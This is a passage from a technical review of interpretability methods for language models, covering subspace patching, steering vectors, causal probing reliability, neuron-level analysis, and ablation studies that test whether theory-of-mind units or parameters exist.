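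Exchanging units 1 and 2 completely fixes the problem in this example. They become (1, 0), s stays at −1, and the effect disappears. So if patching a subspace works but patching the larger space that contains it does not, the result is suspect. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can succeed through a dormant pathway of this kind, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. The dispute is about how often it happens, so a researcher who reports a learned subspace still has to check for it.

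More flexible methods make the problem worse. Distributed alignment search can only choose directions, but researchers could train an arbitrary non-linear function to map activations to the variables in their hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues showed that such a function, if expressive enough, can align any network with any algorithm. Large probes are too flexible in the same way.

A subspace that passes its controls may still be only a good place to intervene. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied a network with 192 hidden units that predicts how two objects move and collide. A single change within a four-dimensional subspace put the network on the trajectory for an altered velocity, which it followed for twelve steps without further intervention. The same approach failed its controls for altered positions.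 Liu and Chen do not conclude that the network's state has only four dimensions, since the effect spread quickly from the subspace to the other hidden units.

### Steering that fails or reverses on some inputs

A steering vector can be a poor match for the examples it was computed from, because it is an average. Contrastive activation addition, a common method, uses pairs of prompts in which one prompt shows the target behaviour and the other doesn't. It subtracts the second prompt's activation from the first's in each pair, then averages the differences to get the steering vector. If half of the differences are (1, 2) and half are (1, −2), their average is (1, 0), and its cosine with each difference is only 0.45, where 1 would mean the same direction. Steering along (1, 0) moves both groups partway to their targets but makes none of the larger change needed in the second coordinate.

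Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether such disagreement predicts failure, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the individual differences pointed in similar directions and where the activations for the two kinds of prompt were well separated along v. Braun argues that the method fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Researchers can measure both properties before steering, because they need only the activations used to build the vector.

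Braun reviews earlier work which found that steering often helps on average but has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs. Strong steering can also degrade the text, and a vector may stop working when the prompt changes. An average gain can therefore hide failures on individual inputs. For example, if steering corrects 40 of 100 false-belief answers and spoils 15 others, accuracy rises by 25 points, but calling the vector a "theory-of-mind direction" would not explain the 15 reversals.

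Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering with a vector is therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents the behaviour in that direction.

### Did the intervention do what it was meant to do?

Before drawing conclusions about the model, a researcher can test the intervention itself. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, ask how fully an intervention changes the information it targets and how much other information it disturbs. They used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The interventions were meant to change BERT's information about the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", without disturbing its information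 about the number of "keys", the noun just before the gap.

To see what an intervention had done, the team trained separate "validation" probes on other data, in which the two numbers were independent of each other. Without this precaution, a probe for the subject could have relied partly on the distractor. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output comes to the intended result:

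completeness = 1 − δ(observed, intended)

Here δ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the intervention should turn "singular" into "plural", completeness is the probability that the probe assigns to "plural". If the intervention should erase grammatical number, the probe should assign 50% to each option, and the formula doubles δ so that the scale still runs from 0 to 1.

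A second score measures how little the probe for the other noun changes:

preservation = 1 − δ(before, after) / m

where m is the largest change possible. Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it concerns information in the activations rather than scores for abilities, so "preservation" avoids a clash. They combine the two scores into reliability with the harmonic mean, 2CP / (C + P). An intervention that does nothing has perfect preservation, but its reliability is low because it doesn't change the target.

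The results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, were:

| Method | Intended change | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switch the number, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switch the number, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switch the number, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switch the number, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
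| INLP | Erase the number, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase the number, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the direction it finds from the activations. Its completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still assigned about 83% probability, on average, to one grammatical number (singular or plural). AlterRep used the same classifiers but pushed the activations to the opposite side instead of erasing the difference, and it reached a completeness of 1.00. At most settings, it also made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, whereas BERT's original accuracy was 98.6%.

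Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing fails because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the altered activations correspond to no possible input. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, which may account for part of the low score. The same reasoning favours switching beliefs over erasing them in experiments on theory of mind. It is easy to write a story in which Maxi watched the move, and running the model on that story gives natural activations for comparison.

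No method worked well in every layer. The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. These results come from one grammatical task with two properties, in a small model from 2018. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its method, HDMI, achieved full completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of the tests. Beliefs are harder to check this way, because a researcher has to decide which other information a change of belief should not affect. For example, changing the model's representation of where Maxi thinks the chocolate is should preserve its representation of where the chocolate really is, but should change what the model predicts he will do.

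### Which components to perturb

Many researchers moved away from single neurons because they worried that ablating a component with several roles would also damage other abilities. A neuron here means a value inside a feed-forward block. Each neuron j adds its activation aⱼ times a fixed vector wⱼ to the residual stream, so ablating it removes aⱼwⱼ. Ablating a unit of the stream instead deletes one coordinate of everything that earlier components have added.

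The common explanation for neurons with several roles is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Researchers responded with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, but this loses information. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with such reconstructions in 2024, using a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An experimenter who ablates a feature may therefore be studying a slightly different model from the original.

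In late 2026, several groups argued that neurons had been abandoned too early. In his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He calls the audit preliminary and notes that the figure depends on how much weak activations count and what qualifies as a single job. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The two figures come from different models and criteria, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading them as a jump from one to the other. In a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning.

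In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence thus comes from the few inputs on which it is strongly active. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons and used them to simulate the neurons' activations. Inserting these into the model repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that such a repair could achieve. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, without training a dictionary.

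Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John".

That example also shows that a neuron can have a clear function without being specific to one ability. Ablating the "John" neuron could harm answers about both computer security and the Bible. Similarly, a neuron that promotes the name of a place might contribute to false-belief items, geography questions and following directions. Ablating it would not selectively impair theory of mind, even though its role would be easy to interpret.

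Researchers still disagree about whether individual neurons have single meanings. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* assumes that each neuron contributes to several features, in a way that depends on context. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. In the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because it may play a different role in combination with others. Tigges and colleagues themselves accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

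If a neuron is barely active on the Maxi stories, researchers can learn little about it from an unchanged score after ablation, so they should first check how active it is on the test items. If a neuron has several roles, they can limit their intervention to the range of activations linked to the target concept. Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that this harmed other concepts and general performance much less than disabling the whole neuron did.

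The right component otherwise depends on the hypothesis. Attention heads suit the claim that a model carries Maxi's belief from the middle of the story to the question, because only heads move information between positions. Sets of neurons suit claims about what the model adds at one position, such as the name of a cupboard. If the belief is spread over many neurons, a direction or a small subspace may capture it better than any single neuron, but a learned subspace needs extra checks.

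## Does disabling units that respond to stories about minds impair theory of mind?

Before researchers can ablate a subnetwork, they have to decide which units belong to it. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they look for the brain regions involved in theory of mind. They compare brain activity during stories about minds with activity during similar stories about something else, and they call such a set of stories a localizer. Three teams have used localizers to choose units in language models and then disabled those units. Their conclusions range from some models having specialised units to the disabling having no special effect.

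### From brain scans to units

Dufour, Redcay and colleagues (2013), in *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample*, pooled eight years of scans from 493 adults, 31 of them with autism. The participants read or heard stories in which a character forms a false belief, and stories in which a photograph, map or painting goes out of date. Both kinds involve an outdated representation of the world, but only the belief stories place it in someone's mind. Extra activity during the belief stories should therefore reflect reasoning about minds, and not just the effort of keeping an outdated representation apart from reality. Most participants got 10 to 16 stories of each kind. The version of the task in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* has two runs of under five minutes, each with five stories of each kind.

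The first studies of language models borrowed a set of ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories. Here is one of each, retold briefly:

> The Garcias leave a game at 3–3 because they expect rain to stop it. While they are on the subway the rain clears, and the game ends 5–3. True or false: when they get home, the Garcias think the score is 5–3.

> Novels and other books from the early 1900s describe a country's booming economy. Then a plague strikes and the economy collapses. True or false: novels from the early 1900s show a prosperous country.

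The stories match in structure, but their answers are "false" and "true", and one is about a family and a game while the other is about a country and its books. A language model's activations may differ between the stories for any of these reasons.

To apply the localizer, a researcher runs the model on all the stories and saves the activation of every unit after every layer. Welch's t-test then compares the two kinds of story for each unit:

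t = (m_B − m_P) / √(s_B²/n_B + s_P²/n_P)

Here m is the unit's average activation on the belief (B) or photograph (P) stories, s² is its variance, and n is the number of stories. If a unit averages 1.2 on ten belief stories and 0.8 on ten photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on each, t is about 2.2. With 100 stories of each kind and the same averages and standard deviations, t would be about 7.1, because averages over more stories vary less by chance.

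The researcher ranks the units by t, sets the top 1% to zero and tests the model again. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 units, so the top 1% is 1,310 units.

This rule selects 1,310 units even if none of them has anything to do with beliefs. With ten stories of each kind, chance alone would give about 1% of units a t-value above 2.55. Brain imaging has safeguards against such false positives. Dufour and colleagues searched only inside regions that had responded in a separate half of their participants. They also required each responsive point to touch at least ten others, a test that can't be applied to a transformer's units because they have no neighbours in this sense.

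Even in people, the localizer measures a response rather than an ability. Dufour and colleagues found no difference in the size, location or strength of the activity between the participants with autism and the other participants, although those with autism had shown clear difficulties with theory of mind in earlier tests of moral judgement.

### Clear effects for language, mixed effects for minds

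AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, first tried the method on language. They compared units' responses to 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then disabled the "language units", those that responded most strongly to the sentences. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". With its top 1% of language units disabled, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still completed the sentence normally with the same number of random units disabled. Averaged over ten models and three language benchmarks, accuracy fell from 73% to 45% with language units disabled and to 71% with random units disabled.

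They then used the twenty stories above to select theory-of-mind units in ten models, and tested the models on ToMi, a benchmark of short, computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object while another character is present or away. The version they used has 231 false-belief and 389 true-belief questions, each with two possible answers. A model's answer is the option to which it assigns the higher probability.

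The team reports specialised theory-of-mind units in only four of the ten models. Their published scores show how much the models differ (all figures are percentages correct):

| Model | False belief: intact | Theory-of-mind units off | Random units off | True belief: intact | Theory-of-mind units off | Random units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 68.5 |
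| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 86.4 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 60.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2-13B each lost 14 to 16 points on false-belief tasks, against 4 to 10 points under the random control. Their true-belief scores barely changed. This is roughly what we would expect if the units helped the models keep a character's belief separate from reality. The results also fit a weaker reading, in which the damage made the models slightly worse at everything and slightly more likely to name the object's real location. These two effects would cancel out on true-belief tasks and add up on false-belief ones.

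Phi-3.5-mini lost even more on false beliefs, 33 points, but it gained 12 on true beliefs, and disabling random units had almost the same effect. Disabling units mostly made it name the real location more often. Llama-3.2-3B nearly always named the real location before any units were disabled, so it had little theory of mind to impair. In Qwen2.5-3B, disabling random units had a far larger effect than disabling the selected ones.

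Across all ten models, with the two halves of the test counted equally, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 60.0% when the theory-of-mind units were disabled and to 60.1% when random units were disabled. Qwen2.5-3B accounts for much of this similarity, but the difference is still small without it (59.2% with theory-of-mind units disabled and 60.9% with random units disabled). The evidence for specialised units therefore comes from particular models, not from a general trend.

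Disabling 2% of the units instead of 1% had a much larger effect on Mistral. Its false-belief accuracy fell to 40.3%, compared with 66.7% under the random control. But its true-belief accuracy rose to 72.0%, so part of the fall again came from a shift towards answering with the real location.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for reasoning units by comparing hard sums (with numbers between 100 and 200) with easy ones (numbers up to 20). They expected that disabling these units would do more damage on harder mathematics questions, and they report this pattern in three models. But in one of these, Phi-3.5-mini, the published scores fell by 14 points on the easiest questions and by under 5 on the hardest, the opposite of what they expected. Several of the other models were close to guessing on the mathematics test before any units were disabled.

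The team suggests that specialised systems for reasoning and theory of mind may be sparser or harder to find than the one for language. The theory-of-mind units were also spread more widely across the layers than the language units, perhaps because twenty stories are too few to identify them.

### A larger test finds no special effect

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more models and stricter comparisons, using the same twenty stories and t-test. Eleven language models took three theory-of-mind tests: the 231 false-belief questions from ToMi, 686 questions from OpenToM about longer and more natural stories, and 642 questions from FanToM about conversations that characters join and leave. Five vision-language models took only the mathematics tests that include images.

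For each model, the team disabled the 1% of units with the highest t, the 1% with the lowest t, or a random 1%, repeating the random draw 15 times. Disabling the top units did not lower scores on any of the benchmarks significantly more than the controls did. On the text-only mathematics test, disabling the units with the lowest t lowered scores significantly more than disabling either the top units or random ones.

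The team also disabled the units from the arithmetic localizer and gave the models the theory-of-mind tests. This hurt performance on all three tests more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did. If the localizers had separated two abilities, the arithmetic units should have mattered less than the theory-of-mind units for questions about belief.

Much of the apparent contradiction between these results and the earlier ones comes from the analysis. Jamaa and colleagues tested the average effect across models, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues drew conclusions about individual models. The earlier study also shows no clear average effect. Across its ten models, disabling theory-of-mind units lowered false-belief accuracy by only 2.9 points more than disabling random units did, with a standard error of about 4 points. Both datasets are compatible with specialised units in a minority of models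 and no effect in the rest.

Disabling the units with the lowest t may also have done harm because these units distinguish belief stories from photograph stories. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated units, but the t-test is signed, so a unit with t = −6 responds much more to photograph stories than to belief stories. Its activation distinguishes the two kinds as well as that of a unit with t = +6, and later layers could use either unit. Units that respond equally to both kinds have a t near zero, and this experiment did not test them as a separate group.

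The arithmetic result is harder to explain away. One possible reason is that the arithmetic localizer used 100 problems of each kind, so it may have identified strongly responding units more reliably, and these units may be important for many tasks. Another is that the models had to answer by generating an option's letter, a separate skill that ablation can disrupt. Under either explanation, the damage is weak evidence about theory of mind in particular. The tests also lacked matching true-belief stories, so the scores can't distinguish a loss of theory of mind from a shift towards choosing the real location.

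### A hundred stories per condition

The researchers behind *On Emergent Social World Models* suspected that ten stories were too few. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new ones, modelled on materials from earlier brain-imaging studies. The stories fall into 14 conditions of 100 each, grouped into four sets:

| Set | Stories meant to require reasoning about minds | Control stories |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs; desires that events may frustrate | False photographs; descriptions of people; descriptions of things; mechanical causes |
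| CommunicativeIntent | Deceptive remarks; ironic remarks | Literal remarks; irrelevant remarks |
| GameBeliefs | A player's beliefs in an economic game | The outcome of the same game |
| MoralIntent | Knowingly harming someone | Accidentally harming oneself |

GameBeliefs avoids much of the vocabulary problem because its two conditions use the same story with different questions. In one story, Nora wants to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The theory-of-mind question is what Ben believes about the offer, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.

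The team derived eight localizers from these sets. Five used the ordinary comparison, one for each set and one for all the stories together. The other three used a stricter rule, which scored each unit by its lowest t-value across all pairings of a theory-of-mind condition with a control condition. A unit that responded to false beliefs but not to desires would score poorly. The researchers selected only units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1% of the total. As a control, they disabled an equal number of units with the smallest differences.

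They ran the experiment on 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model took 19 to 24 tests of theory of mind and pragmatics, all of which it had passed at above-chance level beforehand, so every model had something to lose. Pragmatics is the ability to work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words, for example when they are being ironic. The researchers expected it to share units with theory of mind, and they made six predictions about what would happen when they disabled the selected units. These are the estimates across all models and localizers:

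| Prediction | Estimate (95% interval) | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind scores fall | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
| They fall more than with control units off | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
| Pragmatics scores fall | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
| They fall more than with control units off | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| General language scores do not fall | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes, in that the interval includes zero |
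| Pragmatics scores fall more than general language scores | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

The estimates are regression coefficients, not percentage points. On the scale that such regressions normally use, 0.25 means a fall of about 5 points for a model that starts at 70%, and 0.06 means about 1 point. Disabling the selected units therefore lowered theory-of-mind scores only slightly more than disabling the control units, which produced a fall about three quarters as large.

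The failed prediction weakens the case for a specifically social subnetwork. The estimates for general language are imprecise because they come from only two benchmarks, one on grammar and the other on whether one sentence follows from another. The interval runs from −0.10 to 0.35, so the damage to language could be as large as the damage to theory of mind.

The effects also varied widely between localizers, which the averages don't show. Only GameBeliefs and the two versions of LatentBeliefs impaired theory of mind more than their controls did, and the stricter version of LatentBeliefs did so only barely. For the other five localizers, the control units did slightly more harm, but none of these differences was clear. GameBeliefs had by far the largest effect on theory of mind (0.59), but it was also the only localizer that clearly lowered general language scores (by 0.36, with an interval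 from 0.06 to 0.64). The ordinary LatentBeliefs localizer gives the best evidence for a selective effect. It lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.34, 0.27 more than its control did, without a clear effect on language.

The researchers then tested 13 of the models on two more kinds of reasoning task, entity tracking and analogies. In entity tracking, a text lists the contents of several boxes and the model has to say what is in one of them. For most localizers, including GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs, disabling the selected units impaired entity tracking more than anything else they tested. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent.

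False-belief items require entity tracking, which doesn't itself involve reasoning about minds. To predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, a model has to keep track of the chocolate and both cupboards. The selected units may therefore help track where things are, while other components infer what Maxi knows. The researchers conclude that theory of mind and pragmatics may share mechanisms for entity tracking, in addition to any social mechanisms.

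### What changed between the experiments

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | *On Emergent Social World Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories per condition | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Activations from | All tokens, averaged | All tokens, averaged | Last token before the answer |
| Control units | Random, 3 draws | Random, 15 draws; lowest t | Smallest difference |
| Answer | More probable option | Generated letter | More probable option, adjusted for length |
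| Tests | ToMi, both halves | Three false-belief tests | 19 to 24 tests of theory of mind and pragmatics |

*On Emergent Social World Models* attributes its more positive result to the larger set of stories. More stories make the selection of units more stable, as a study of grammar shows. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of localizer to 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences for each. When they selected units using each half of the pairs separately, the two selections overlapped by 63% to 95%. With scrambled labels, the overlap was about 1%, the level expected by chance. Splitting the original theory-of-mind localizer in half would leave only five stories of each kind in each half.

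Even when the same units are selected consistently, a model may not depend on them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no relation between how consistently a phenomenon selected the same units and how much disabling those units hurt performance. Disabling the selected units lowered grammatical accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the average for individual models ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points. Similarly, the units that MoralIntent selected responded reliably to new stories, yet disabling them hurt theory of mind no more than disabling their controls did.

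The choice of token may matter as much as the number of stories. Averaging activations over all tokens gives most of the weight to the wording of the story and very little to the point where the model has to answer. If a unit responds only at the last of 100 tokens, averaging shrinks its response by a factor of 100. The last token is a better place to look for the result of the model's reasoning, but activations there also reflect the answer the model is about to give.

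Disabling the CommunicativeIntent units had no special effect, which puzzled the researchers. The answer choices could explain this. Every question in this set asked whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The right answer was always "deceitful" or "ironic" in the theory-of-mind stories, and "literal" or "meaningless" in the controls. The localizer may just have found units that prepare one pair of words rather than the other, which would fit with the units being concentrated in the last layers.

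Each kind of control unit has its own weakness. A few random draws can mislead if some units are far more important than others. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, false-belief accuracy was 46.9% with a random 1% of units disabled, but 64.1% with a random 2%. Using fifteen draws reduces this risk. Units with the smallest differences vary less from run to run, but they may be unusually unimportant in general, which would make it too easy for theory-of-mind units to look important by comparison. Units with the lowest t are a poor control because they respond strongly to the contrast. *On Emergent Social World Models* ranked units by the size of the difference, ignoring its direction, so a unit with a strongly negative t could count as a theory-of-mind unit there and as a control unit for Jamaa and colleagues.

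The experiments also scored answers differently, which matters because a model that can no longer produce the right letter may still assign the right answer a higher probability. Model size probably matters less, since *On Emergent Social World Models* found no clear difference between small, medium and large models in how much the ablations hurt theory of mind or pragmatics. The experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference produced the more positive result. An experiment could settle part of the question by running the 1,400 stories through the same models twice, once with averaged activations and once with the last token, using the same tests and random controls.

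### Units that respond and units that matter

All three experiments choose units by how differently they respond to two kinds of story, but a unit can respond strongly without affecting the model's answer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real* (2026) makes this point about neurons that respond to a particular language. Across 17 models, the effects of disabling such neurons depended partly on how the researchers measured each neuron's importance. The only conclusion that held up across their analyses was that most models contain some language-specific structure.

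The alternative is to select components by their estimated effect on the answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* does this for neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, with a method called attribution patching. It uses pairs of prompts that are nearly identical but have different right answers. In one example, someone either takes credit for another person's work or helps with a flat tyre, and the model has to infer whether the other person feels anger or gratitude. The importance of neuron j is approximately

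(a_j(x′) − a_j(x)) × ∂L/∂a_j

Here a_j(x) and a_j(x′) are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and L is the model's preference for one answer over the other. The derivative measures how much L changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A neuron whose activation differs by 5 between the prompts has zero importance if its derivative is zero, while one that differs by only 0.2 has an importance of 0.6 if its derivative is 3. A localizer could easily rank these two neurons in the opposite order. Researchers can also select individual parameters by how sensitive the model's performance is to them.

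The team selected the top 0.1% of neurons on one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative prompt, and tested the model on other tasks. Neurons selected on a social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on tasks in language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. The effect was selective, but the within-domain drop was smaller for social tasks than for any of the other three domains. For formal reasoning, the corresponding figures were 32.0% and 3.0%.

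Shared vocabulary could produce some of this selectivity, since social tasks mention people and feelings. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. So the social neurons in the newer models probably do more than recognise social words. However, the social tasks include inferring emotions from events, so the 7.9% does not measure false-belief reasoning.

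## Is theory of mind stored in a few parameters or attention heads?

A localizer chooses units by how they respond to stories, but researchers can also choose components by how much the model's answers depend on them. Two teams have done this for theory of mind, and both report that the answers depend heavily on a tiny part of the model. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed at most 0.005% of a model's parameters, and its scores fell. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, found single attention heads without which small models mostly failed to report what a character believes.

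### Choosing parameters by their gradients

For question i, the loss ℓᵢ is low when the model gives the right final word a high probability. The derivative ∂ℓᵢ/∂θⱼ measures how quickly the loss changes as parameter θⱼ changes. Wu and colleagues score each parameter by its average squared derivative over n questions:

Fⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂θⱼ)²

These scores are the diagonal entries of a matrix called the empirical Fisher information. Squaring the derivatives before averaging them keeps opposite effects from cancelling. If raising a parameter helps on one story and hurts on another, with derivatives of −0.3 and +0.3, the average derivative is 0 but the score is 0.09.

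The score is meant to predict the damage from changing the parameter by an amount δ:

increase in loss ≈ ½ Fⱼ δ²

This assumes that the loss is already near a minimum, so that a small change in either direction raises it. That is reasonable for text like the model's training data, but less so for a new set of false-belief questions. In the formula, the effect also depends on how far a parameter moves, so a high score alone is not enough for a large effect. A parameter with a score of 0.09 that moves by 0.1 adds 0.00045 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.01 that moves by 1 adds 0.005.

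The team applied the scores separately to seven matrices in every layer, four from the attention block and three from the feed-forward block. In each matrix, they selected the share κ of parameters with the highest scores. For Llama-3-8B, κ was 0.003%, or about 500 of the 16.8 million parameters in a matrix that computes queries. Perturbing all the selected parameters also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the team computed the same scores on C4, a large collection of web pages, and dropped every parameter that also ranked in the top κ there. They then set each remaining selected parameter to the average of the unselected parameters in the same matrix.

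Dropping parameters this way can miss some that aren't specific to theory of mind. For example, one that ranks 500th for theory of mind and 510th for web text stays in the selection. Parameters that matter for finding a detail several sentences back may also score low on C4, because a model can predict many words of web text from the few words before them.

### What the average hides

The test comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). Half of its 40 tasks use mislabeled containers. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label without looking inside, and the model has to complete a sentence in which she tells a friend what she has found. Three control stories give her a true belief: the label is correct, a cousin tells her what the bag contains, or she looks inside. The other half of the tasks use moved objects, as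 in the Maxi story, again with three controls. Each task also has reversed versions with the two items swapped. Kosinski counts a task as solved only if the model gets all 16 of its prompts right, which is even stricter than the joint score. Wu and colleagues instead report a percentage for each condition and the average of all eight.

On that average, their preprint of April 2025 has Llama-3-8B falling from 61.7% to 49.0%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.14 to 7.46. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Changing the same number of random parameters had almost no effect. The scores for each condition, before and after the perturbation, are more complicated:

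| Condition | Right answer | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents: false belief | What the label says | 66.0 → 32.0 | 87.5 → 96.0 |
| Contents: correct label | Label and contents agree | 83.5 → 82.5 | 74.0 → 63.5 |
| Contents: someone tells her | The real contents | 94.5 → 81.5 | 89.5 → 66.5 |
| Contents: she looks inside | The real contents | 42.0 → 50.0 | 41.0 → 17.0 |
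| Moved object: false belief | The first place | 48.0 → 20.0 | 68.0 → 64.0 |
| Moved object: nobody moves it | The first place | 63.0 → 50.5 | 60.5 → 60.5 |
| Moved object: someone tells him | The new place | 73.0 → 50.5 | 47.0 → 23.0 |
| Moved object: he watches the move | The new place | 23.5 → 25.0 | 19.0 → 23.0 |

The column for Llama-3-8B looks like a loss of theory of mind. Its false-belief scores fell by 34 and 28 points, while the six controls fell by under 7 on average. The Instruct version shows nearly the opposite. Its score on the false-belief stories about contents rose to 96%, but it did much worse when Sam had looked inside the bag. If these parameters were for reasoning about false beliefs, damaging them should not have raised that score. The perturbation more likely made the model rely on the label regardless of what Sam knew, and also caused some general damage.

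Among the fourteen models in the table that share Llama's way of encoding word positions, accuracy fell by an average of 12.7 points on the controls and 8.7 on the false-belief items, and only five models lost more on false beliefs. Five of the fourteen had started with under 30% of the false-belief items right, so their scores on those items could not fall far. Without those five models, the average falls are about equal, at 13.5 points on the controls and 13.1 on the false-belief items. The largest falls, about 18 points in each half of the test, were on stories in which someone tells the character the truth.

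The average is also a poor measure of theory of mind, because a model that always named the real contents or location would get both false-belief conditions wrong and all six controls right. It would score 75%, more than any intact model in the table.

Wu and colleagues tried 25 values of κ for each model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most. Choosing the lowest of 25 scores exaggerates the drop unless the analysis corrects for that choice. Even so, the reported value for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered its average score by only 0.1 points, and its score on false beliefs about contents rose from 18.5% to 54.5%.

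The random control is weak evidence here, because parameters differ enormously in importance. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that a few "super weights" are critical to the whole model in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, although zeroing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. A random sample of a few parameters per hundred thousand would almost never include such weights, but a gradient-based search might. The control therefore shows only that the selected parameters matter for something. To show that they matter for theory of mind in particular, researchers would need to compare them with parameters selected in the same way for another task that depends on the prompt, such as finding a phone number in a long message. Wu and colleagues did not run this comparison.

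### Theory of mind, or attention to the story?

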